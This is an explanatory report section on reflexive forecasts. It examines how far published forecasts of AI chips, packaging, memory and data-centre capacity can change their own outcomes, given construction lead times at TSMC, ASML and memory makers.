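# Chip capacity, power supply and construction times as limits on how far AI forecasts change their own outcomes

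## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and what AI computing is made of

A reflexive forecast is a forecast whose publication changes the outcome it predicts. Investors, managers and officials read the forecast and act on it, which moves the outcome towards the predicted figure or away from it. Social scientists have studied this problem for about a century. It arises for AI because analysts, companies and governments regularly publish figures on chips, data centres, electricity and adoption, and these figures are read by the people who make decisions about them. A forecast's effect on its own outcome depends on how quickly its readers can change what it describes, and at first they can change very little about much of the equipment behind AI.

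Suppose two recent forecasts had come out on the same morning. *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, puts worldwide shipments of high-end AI accelerators for cloud data centres at 26 million in 2027. (An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need.) *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI and that the expected share six months later was 22%.

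Suppose readers believe both forecasts. A manager who learns that a fifth of all firms will soon use AI can buy a subscription that afternoon. Her decision can reach the statistics within weeks, because the Census Bureau runs its survey every two weeks and counts firms that used AI in the previous two, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A cloud company that reads the chip forecast and wants more chips can place a larger order just as quickly, but the order doesn't itself add manufacturing capacity. DIGITIMES expects one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to package 85.8% of those 26 million chips, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that new machines for its packaging lines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. If TSMC ordered machines in response to a November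 forecast, they would arrive in the summer of 2027 at the earliest. They could add some output in the last months of the year, provided that other suppliers had raised their own output in time to keep the machines busy.

### What makes a forecast reflexive

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the standard example of a forecast that makes itself true. An imaginary bank in 1932 is solvent and well run. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail, depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

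Other forecasts defeat themselves. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a case that the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe him and switch land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price perhaps rises a little. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a quicker example, in which a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it. They also report that the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that such feedback invalidates economic forecasts in general, and that three economists disputed this in the 1950s by showing that a forecaster who allows for the reaction can still be right under certain conditions.

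Philosophers have disagreed about which predictions count as reflexive. Buck set four conditions: the forecast would have had a different truth-value if its publication status had been different; that status gave people the beliefs that mattered; people believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so had they seen it; and something about the publication or its effects was abnormal or unexpected. Ten years later George Romanos replaced these with a single test, whether the way the forecaster words and spreads a prediction helps make it true or false. Harel thinks this test is too loose. If a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in certain open journals, publishes the prediction in one of them, and is right only because that paper raised the count by one, Romanos would have to call the prediction reflexive, although nobody reacted to it.

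For forecasts of quantities, the most useful amendment comes from Kopec (2011), who argues in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that publication need only change the probability of the event. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins fall his way, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith now wins only if all ten coins fall his way, so the announcement has made a Jones victory very likely, though not certain. The effect of a shipment forecast is also a matter of degree. Nobody expects shipments of exactly 26 million chips, so what matters is the forecast's sensitivity, which is how much total shipments change per unit of change in the published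 forecast.

In practice, a forecast is reflexive only if people hear it, believe it and have the means to act on it. Merton's depositors heard the rumour, believed it and could withdraw their money on demand. If the bank had closed for a week, they could not have withdrawn their money that week, however firmly they believed the rumour. Similarly, Buck's growers can do little in response to a forecast once they have sown their fields.

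Even if everyone reads and believes a forecast, a supply limit can mean that for a time nobody can make more of the thing in question. How long this lasts depends on the lead time, which runs from ordering something to its working use, and on the horizon, which runs from the forecast's publication to the date it is about. When the horizon is shorter than the lead time, output can come only from committed capacity, meaning plant that already operates, is under construction or is on firm order.

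Factory capacity limits how far forecasts can raise chip output, but bad news could still cut output below that limit if enough buyers cancelled their orders. At present, that would take a great deal of bad news. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so a cancelled order would probably go to the next company in line.

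### The chain that produces AI computing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes chip production as a series of interdependent steps that can grow only as fast as the slowest one. The first step is design, by a company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. It takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, and produces files that describe the chip's physical layout. Most designers own no factory, so they send the files to TSMC.

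TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that typically measure 300 millimetres across. Wafers that carry processors are called logic wafers, to distinguish them from those that carry memory. The most complex machine in the process etches features smaller than a virus, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and are the most expensive component of an AI chip. The stacks go to TSMC, which joins them to the processor dies in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its own process CoWoS. Server makers then mount the finished chips on boards with networking equipment and ordinary processors. The servers go into a data centre, which must power and cool them around the clock.

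A shortage at any of these points holds up everything after it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies logic wafers, packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in chip production, all in tight supply since 2023. Its accounts for September 2025 include Nvidia chips that had used up their logic wafers but could not compute anything because they had not yet received memory or packaging.

The binding limit on AI computing is the input whose shortage sets the total at a given moment, and that input changes over time. Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. A year later, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) reported that North American data centres had built up large backlogs of unfinished work because they lacked power. An optimistic forecast may therefore attract investment without coming true,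 because spending on packaging lines adds no working computers while finished ones lack electricity.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts measure total capacity in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

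Measured growth in chip supply can depend considerably on the unit used. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, but doubled to 2 million when measured in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they are based on paper specifications and ignore memory and the links between chips. Using a broader index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

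Power companies and data-centre builders count in gigawatts instead. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so a million chips draw a gigawatt. A data centre needs roughly twice what its chips draw, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the demand of those 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI counts only the chips' rated draw, so the data centres would need something like 20 gigawatts. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt also rises, because leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. A gigawatt of data centre that opens in 2027 will therefore hold far more computing than one that opened in 2024.

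Forecasts also differ in whether they concern a year's output or the installed total, and headlines often blur the two. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, over several years, by the end of 2025. DIGITIMES's figure of 26 million is for 2027 alone. Even the total has more than one meaning, because a chip that a customer has bought may still be in a crate. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the estimate for the end of 2025 is 20 million H100-equivalents sold and 16 million in operation, on the assumption that installation takes one quarter. (The average chip sold up to then was about as powerful as one H100, which is why the two counts of 20 million agree.)

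Growth ties output and total together. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If yearly output grows at that rate and no chips retire, each year's output is 0.4 of the next year's, and the sum of all output so far is

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

times the latest year's. The latest year thus supplies about 60% of everything ever installed. If a forecast somehow raised that year's output by 10%, the installed total would rise by only 6%, since nobody can revise the chips of earlier years. The total is harder for an audience to move than the output, though at this pace of growth not by much.

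### Insensitive, predictable and unchangeable

Even if a forecast's readers cannot change a number, it may still be hard to predict reliably. And even if it can be predicted reliably, it may still be possible to do something about it.

DIGITIMES expects 4.65 million AI servers to ship worldwide in 2027. Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute expects 5.4 million, as reported by Lee (2026) in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*. The second figure is 16% higher, and the two forecasts appeared less than three months apart. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an AI server, but specialists who follow the same factories can still differ widely about a quantity that their forecasts will barely affect. Chip output is also exposed to accidents, which happen regardless of what anyone forecasts. An earthquake that stopped TSMC's Taiwanese plants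 for some months would ruin both forecasts.

Adoption is the opposite case, because readers can change it and it has lately been easy to predict. The Census survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compared their answers with what they later reported. In the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. The forecast from late 2025 was much closer. Slightly more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for early 2025, when about 9% of firms had such plans. (The jump from 9% to 20% is partly due to a change in wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began to ask about AI in any business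 function, instead of only in producing goods or services.) Firms were describing their own plans, which by 2025 they mostly carried out, so we cannot tell from the match whether publishing the expectations helped to fulfil them.

Governments have already changed where chips go and who can make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. The controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. A government could also order a factory to stop work tomorrow, though it could not get a new one built by next year. If officials gave that order because a forecast of chip output had alarmed them, the forecast would be strongly reflexive. Calling next year's chip output insensitive to forecasts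 therefore assumes that nobody with the power to halt production will do so because of a published forecast.

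## How to measure a forecast's effect on its outcome over time

If an analyst forecasts chip output for next year and for 2031 on the same day, readers can do far more to change output in 2031. To measure this difference, we need a rule that gives the outcome that would follow from each possible forecast. Economists wrote down such a rule in the 1950s, but it did not include time. We can add time by using the economics of investment and later work on populations that react slowly.

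### Forecasts that come true after publication

Write ŷ for the published forecast and y for the outcome. The response function R links them:

y = R(ŷ)

If nobody reacts, R gives the same outcome for every forecast. R slopes upward for Merton's bank, because a higher predicted chance of failure makes failure more likely. It slopes downward for Buck's wheat, because growers who expect a large crop sow less.

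Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three concluded that it could if the outcome lies within fixed bounds and R, which maps the forecast to the outcome, is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

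The proof is short for a single quantity. Suppose the outcome is how full a road is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Because R is continuous, the outcome doesn't jump as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, so the two must be equal at some value. A forecast of that value comes true if published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this is the intermediate value theorem. The general result, for several quantities at once, needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

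Suppose drivers avoid the road in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of ŷ leaves it R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ full. A forecast of 0.2 then leaves the road 0.8 full, but a forecast of 0.5 comes true even though every driver has read it and reacted. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, wrote that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative of this kind.

Without continuity the result can fail. If every driver takes the road when the forecast is below 0.5 and avoids it otherwise, the road is always either jammed or empty, and no single forecast is right. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may choose her announcements at random can still match the outcome on average, however abruptly people react. On this road, she could announce 0.49 on about half of the days and 0.50 on the rest.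 The road would be jammed on the 0.49 days and empty on the 0.50 days, so forecasts and outcomes would both average about 0.5, but every day she would be wrong by about half the road's capacity. Perdomo's proof also covers much stricter tests of accuracy than a simple average. He concludes that forecasts that pass these tests always exist and that a computer can find them efficiently, but that they may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

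Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to do this she would need to know R, including how far people will believe her, and each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. His model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing a road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even if she doesn't know how far people believe her. When nearly everyone is a tracker, whether she can do so depends on her credibility. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may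 not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

For chip output, the fixed point identifies a forecast that would come true. We also want to know how far a different forecast would have moved the outcome, which depends on how steep R is.

### Sensitivity

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, put a number on this steepness. They had machine-learning models in mind, such as a bank's model that scores loan applicants, who then change their finances to get a better score. Here the forecast is a whole model, with settings θ, and the outcome is a whole population of applicants, D(θ), which results from using that model. They call the response ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

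W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

The left-hand side is the "earth mover's distance" between the two populations. If each population were a heap of soil, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much soil moves and how far. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' settings. So ε caps how much the population can change per unit of change in the model. If ε is 0, the population is the same whichever model the bank uses, so predictions have no effect on outcomes.

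A forecast of chip output is one number about a total, which makes the condition much simpler:

|R(ŷ) − R(ŷ′)| ≤ ε · |ŷ − ŷ′|

With ε at 0.2, raising the published forecast by 100 can raise the outcome by 20 at most.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the chance the forecaster announces. If she announces 70%, the true chance becomes 74%. If she then announces 74%, it becomes 74.8%. Each revision cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size, and the announcements settle at 75%, where they match the true chance. The four researchers proved that repeated revision always settles in this way if ε is small enough. For squared errors in a case like this one, any ε below 1 is small enough.

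However, the announcement with the smallest average squared error is about 83%, not 75%. Announcing 83% raises the true chance to about 77%. The forecast is then too high, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the bias adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Steering is possible whenever ε is above zero, so a forecaster whose figures can move the outcome may be more accurate by influencing the outcome than by describing it.

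### Populations that react slowly

The 2020 framework leaves out time, so a bank that uses the same model on two dates must get the same population both times. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the population is assumed to settle at some unspecified moment after the model comes into use. Traffic probably settles within hours once navigation systems recommend new routes, but loan applicants may take years. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, give one reason for the delay. If the bank's model favours people with many open credit lines, applicants need time to open them.

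In the "stateful" version that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), the population in each round depends on both the current model and the population in the previous round. One of their examples has several groups of equal size that receive news at different speeds. The first group reacts to the current model, the second to the previous round's model, and so on. With four groups, if the bank introduces a new model and keeps it, a quarter of the population has adapted in the first round and everyone has by the fourth.

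In another of their examples, a fixed share δ of the remaining gap closes in every round:

d_t = (1 − δ) · d_{t−1} + δ · D(θ_t)

Here d_t is the population in round t. If the bank keeps the same model, the share of the full response that has occurred after t rounds is 1 − (1 − δ)^t. If δ is 0.3, that share is 30% after one round, 66% after three and 83% after five. Any estimate of sensitivity therefore needs to state when it was measured, because the same forecast can have a small effect after one round and a large one after ten.

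Memory also makes it harder for a forecaster to settle on a forecast that accounts for her own influence. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the new outcome depends on the last outcome and the latest forecast, each with weight ε. Repeated revision then settles only if ε is below one half, whereas without memory it would settle for any ε below 1.

In both slow populations described above, part of the response arrives in the first round. This fits loan applicants and drivers, since some of them can act right away, but a factory that takes three years to build adds no capacity until it is finished.

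### Why supply takes time

In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) tried to explain the ups and downs of the American economy with a model in which new productive capital takes four periods to build, with spending spread evenly over all four. They fitted the model to quarterly data from after the Second World War, and it matched the data surprisingly well for a model with so few free parameters.

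*Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* tests a variant of the model in which the first period of a project is mostly planning and uses few resources. With this change, the model better accounts for several features of American business cycles, including their persistence. If real projects are like this, a forecast can change a company's plans well before any change is visible in its spending, let alone its output.

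*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, by Majd and Pindyck, lists the usual features of projects such as chip factories. Investors spend in stages, construction can go no faster than some maximum rate, and the project earns nothing until it is complete. But investors can usually change their spending as news arrives, so they can slow a project down or stop it.

Time-to-build explains why the response to a forecast starts late. Le Chatelier's principle, which comes from thermodynamics, explains why the response is larger at longer horizons. Samuelson (1970) illustrates the principle with a balloon in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*. A squeezed balloon shrinks less if insulation traps the heat inside than if the air inside can return to room temperature.

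The economic counterpart is a firm that uses labour and land. If wages rise and the firm can't change how much land it uses, it cuts its labour. If it can also adjust its land, it cuts labour by at least as much. This holds whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes.

Samuelson stated the principle for the inputs a firm buys, not for the output it sells. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, provide what is needed to apply it to supply. They show that it holds whenever adjustment is costly, as long as a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. One of their applications is capital investment. If the price of a firm's product rises once and stays up, there is a best plan for the firm in which its capital follows the path

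x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x̄

where x₀ is the capital it started with and x̄ is what it would choose if adjustment were free. More capital means more output in this model, so supply also rises further at longer horizons. The shape of the costs affects how fast the firm moves along this path, but not the direction. Who decides matters too. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a series of managers who each care only about the current period would move the same way as a far-sighted owner, but may do so more slowly.

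The principle can fail when investment comes in large lumps, as it does for chip factories and power stations. Suppose a firm would ideally expand by 2 units, but the smallest possible expansion is 3. It may well choose 3, because 3 is closer to 2 than 0 is, and its short-run response is then larger than the one it would want in the long run.

### A formula for each horizon

The output of AI computing can't exceed what customers want, or what the available chips, power and sites each allow. It is therefore the smallest of the four:

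output = min(demand, chips, power, sites)

Suppose that demand is 320 units of computing per year, and that chips allow 260, power allows 200 and sites allow 240. Output is 200 because power is the binding limit. If investors respond to a forecast by adding chip production for 50 more units, output stays at 200. Adding enough power for 50 more units would raise output only to 240, because sites would then be the limit.

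Now suppose that demand exceeds supply, that investors read a forecast above what existing commitments can deliver, and that they put their money where the shortage is. A simple way to write the response at horizon h is

R_h(ŷ) = B_h + a · F(h) · (ŷ − B_h)

This formula illustrates the ideas above and is not a published result. B_h is the output that committed capacity will deliver by horizon h, and ŷ − B_h is the gap between the forecast and that output. Investors act on a share a of the gap, which depends on how far they believe the forecast. F(h) is the share of their new investment that is operating by horizon h. It jumps from 0 to 1 when a single factory opens, but rises gradually for many projects with different lead times. Because F never falls as the horizon lengthens, the response is never smaller at a longer horizon, as we would expect from the Le Chatelier principle.

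The formula's sensitivity is a · F(h). In an invented example, committed output is 200 at every horizon, investors act on half of the gap, and 5% of new investment is working after one year, 60% after three and all of it after five.

| Horizon | F(h) | Sensitivity | Outcome if the forecast is 300 | Outcome if the forecast is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.025 | 202.5 | 205 |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 230 | 260 |
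| 5 years | 1 | 0.5 | 250 | 300 |

In the first row, the gap is 100 and investors act on 50, but only 5% of that 50, or 2.5, is working within the year. If the forecaster had announced 400 instead of 300, she would have added only another 2.5. To raise next year's output by 10%, she would have to announce 1,000, five times what committed capacity can deliver. Few investors would believe her, so *a* would drop towards zero and the announcement would have even less effect.

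Stronger belief doesn't make up for a lack of time either. If investors acted on the whole gap instead of half of it, a forecast of 300 would still produce only 205 after one year. After five years it would produce 300 and so come true. When a and F(h) both equal 1, any forecast between 200 and the level of demand is self-fulfilling.

As long as a · F(h) is below 1, however, the only forecast that comes true is B_h, which here equals the output of committed capacity. This is the fixed point of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. Judging forecasters by their accuracy can therefore favor a forecast that has no effect over one that changes the outcome. A forecaster who announces 200 is exactly right and has no effect, while one who announces 300 is wrong by 50 after five years but has led investors to add 50 units that would not otherwise exist.

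To apply the formula to a real forecast, an analyst could estimate B_h from order books and construction schedules, and F(h) from lead times. The share a is much harder to estimate, since nobody observes what investors would have done without the forecast. But if investors don't act on more than the whole gap, a is at most 1, and the sensitivity can't exceed F(h). So an analyst can use lead times alone to set an upper limit on what a forecast can add by a given date, without knowing who believes it.

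Over longer horizons, companies also order equipment for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The analyst would have to add the output of those orders to B_h, or she would credit the forecast with growth that would have happened anyway. Adding it makes the gap smaller but leaves the sensitivity unchanged.

### Where the formula fails

The formula works only for forecasts above committed output. A ceiling on supply limits only increases, so a buyer can respond to a low forecast within days by cancelling an order or leaving chips idle. The formula would wrongly apply the construction delay to these cuts too, giving 197.5 after one year for a forecast of 100.

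For a gloomy forecast, the rule is the minimum that the formula started from. In the example with four limits, demand was 320 and output was 200. If the forecast cuts demand to 220, output stays at 200 because demand still exceeds supply. If it cuts demand to 150, output can fall to 150 as soon as the cancellations take effect.

One of the cost functions that Dekel and colleagues allow is lopsided in the same way, with costly expansion and free contraction. Suppose a firm loses the square of the gap between its actual and ideal size, and expanding costs the square of the expansion. If it wants to grow by 10, it grows by only 5 at first, because that minimizes the sum of the two costs, but if it wants to shrink by 10, it does so at once.

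A pessimistic forecast can also reduce output years later. Committed capacity includes plants under construction, and as Majd and Pindyck note, investors can adjust their spending on unfinished projects. Suppose committed output in three years' time is 260, including 60 from plants still under construction. If the forecast leads investors to stop half of that work, the figure drops to 230. Even if they resume work six months later, projects that were already being built at maximum speed will finish late. B_h is therefore less firm than "committed" suggests, especially where much of the capacity is unfinished.

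The formula also treats lead times as fixed, though an optimistic forecast may shorten them. Investors who believe it may pay for extra shifts or faster delivery. If that raised the share of new investment working after one year from 5% to 15%, the one-year outcome in the example would be 207.5 instead of 202.5. The maximum speed of construction limits this effect.

A forecast can also lengthen lead times by sending every investor to the same few suppliers at once, so that some wait longer than they would have in a quieter year. If the share working after three years fell from 60% to 40%, the three-year outcome would be 220 instead of 230. Which effect is stronger depends on whether suppliers can expand faster than orders arrive. A maker of packaging machines may be able to do that when a maker of gas turbines can't.

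## Chip fabrication, packaging and memory

A forecast published today can't change how many AI chips ship in the next few months, because TSMC has already started making them. A factory with spare capacity would need about half a year to turn a new order into chips. Few factories have spare capacity, so a larger order usually has to wait for new equipment or a new building. Adding a packaging line takes about a year, while building a factory takes three years or more, so a forecast can raise packaging output well before it can raise wafer output.

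### From blank wafer to shipped chip

TSMC builds a chip's circuits one layer at a time. For each layer, its machines lay down a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away part of it. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and wafers also wait between machines. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2021 that fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

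After fabrication, Epoch AI allows one to four weeks to test the wafer and cut it into dies, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Its calculations assume 10 weeks from finished wafer to shipment, with a range of 8 to 14. Adding the fabrication time brings the total to 24 to 30 weeks.

Memory makers meanwhile fabricate their own wafers, cut them up and stack the dies into HBM. The stacks have to be ready when packaging starts, about eight weeks before the chip ships, or the processor dies sit and wait. The two routes also meet earlier than they used to, because TSMC now makes the bottom die of some memory stacks on its 3 nm process. (The "3 nm" is a generation's name, and smaller numbers are newer. The 5 nm generation includes a variant called 4 nm.)

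If an analyst publishes a forecast for 2027 in December 2026, nearly all the chips that will ship before June are already in production. Her readers can affect chip supply only in the second half of the year, and only with equipment they can get working by about the spring.

### How long a factory takes

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach its planned output.

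Building a chip factory starts with a site, permits, water and a large supply of electricity. Contractors then put up the shell and the clean room, a hall whose filtered air keeps dust off the circuits. Engineers install the machines, called tools, and qualify the line by running test wafers until enough dies work and customers accept them. During the ramp-up they add more tools and raise the yield, the share of dies that work.

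The building for TSMC's second factory in Arizona was complete by January 2026, and TSMC has been installing tools there during 2026. It plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months after the building was finished.

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also said that the $52 billion to $56 billion the company planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with the real increase coming in 2028 and 2029. He was in effect describing F(h), the share of new investment that is working at each horizon.

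By July TSMC had raised its budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. The midpoint is 15% higher than before, but the new budget will probably buy less than 15% more capacity. One of the two reasons Wei gave for the increase in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) was that tools had become more expensive. Each unit of capacity also costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. An analyst who assumes that capacity grows in proportion to spending will therefore tend to overestimate capacity.

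A new generation of manufacturing technology takes even longer. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and ramp up. His example was A14, which follows 2 nm and should enter volume production in 2028. Customers can't switch manufacturers quickly either. By Wei's account, they need two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and another one or two to ramp up a product, so Nvidia couldn't use an idle Samsung or Intel factory for next year's chips.

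### Taiwan and the United States

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began high-volume production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. It announced the second in December 2022, with production planned for 2026. After delaying that date, TSMC recently moved it earlier again, but it is still about a year later than originally planned. If production starts in the third quarter of 2027, the second factory will have taken a little longer than the first.

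The Taiwanese schedules look much faster. In April 2026 TSMC said it was adding a 3 nm factory in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. In October it announced another, due in the first half of 2028, as Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also reports. That is about 9 to 14 months from announcement to production for the first factory and 15 to 20 months for the second.

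These gaps can't be full construction times, because Wei allows two to three years for any new factory. TSMC must have been well into the work on the first factory when it was announced, and may have prepared the site of the second. Both join a cluster that already has staff, suppliers and utilities. It is fairer to compare Wei's two to three years with Arizona's four and a half or more, though the Arizona figure includes planning before construction and the delays of a first project abroad. Wei said that work in Taiwan goes especially well because the sites are close to TSMC's existing operations, and that the company still has to work through American permits. He said in April that TSMC had gained a lot of experience in Arizona, so later factories there may go up faster.

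TSMC had started building its second factory in Japan by January 2026 and had chosen its 3 nm process for the factory by April. It expects volume production there in 2028.

### ASML's machines

Every leading-edge factory needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the finest patterns. During TSMC's July call, an analyst noted that ASML had announced the day before that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028. If the extra machines from this mid-2026 decision arrive in 2028, chipmakers as a group can't equip many more leading-edge lines before then, however much they are willing to pay. The new machines must also be installed and qualified before they add to chip output.

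Lithography seems to be a looser limit for TSMC itself. In July its finance chief said that the company prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance and that he foresaw no bottleneck. In October he described equipment supply as tight but gave the same assurance. A chipmaker with machines on order can keep to its schedule, but a company that decides to enter the business after reading an optimistic forecast today would have to wait for earlier orders to be filled. ASML's newest machines, known as High-NA, won't help soon because TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030.

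### Which component ran short

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, packaging and HBM went into the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. No company publishes these totals, so Epoch works them out from revenue.

For logic, Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's supply, which brings the world total to about 445,000. For memory, Epoch divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For packaging, it takes analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

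On the demand side, Epoch starts with the number of chips each company sold. It adds chips that used up components but had not sold, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025. It then shifts the chips back by the manufacturing delays described above and multiplies them by the components that each one needs, with an allowance for failures. The formula for logic is

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

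when each chip uses one die. Packaging yield appears because a failed package usually ruins the processor and memory inside it.

The results show that the binding limit moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter. Their share of HBM rose from about 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later, partly because newer chips carry far more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while its B300 has 288. American export controls also cut China's purchases of HBM, which left more for the four designers.

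The supply of logic wafers was less of a constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers used only about 11% of leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025. Makers of phones, computers and networking equipment used much of the rest, and AI companies could outbid some of them. Epoch expects logic supply to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to 3 nm, and the memory shortage to last through 2027.

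A high share is good evidence of a shortage, but a lower share is weaker evidence of spare capacity. For example, the 16% of packaging that the four designers didn't use in late 2025 includes other companies' chips and errors in the estimate as well as idle lines. Other estimates mostly agree with Epoch's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch's 187,000, and the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch's 69%. Epoch is less confident in its quarterly estimates than in its annual ones, because a small error in the assumed delays can move many chips from one quarter to the next.

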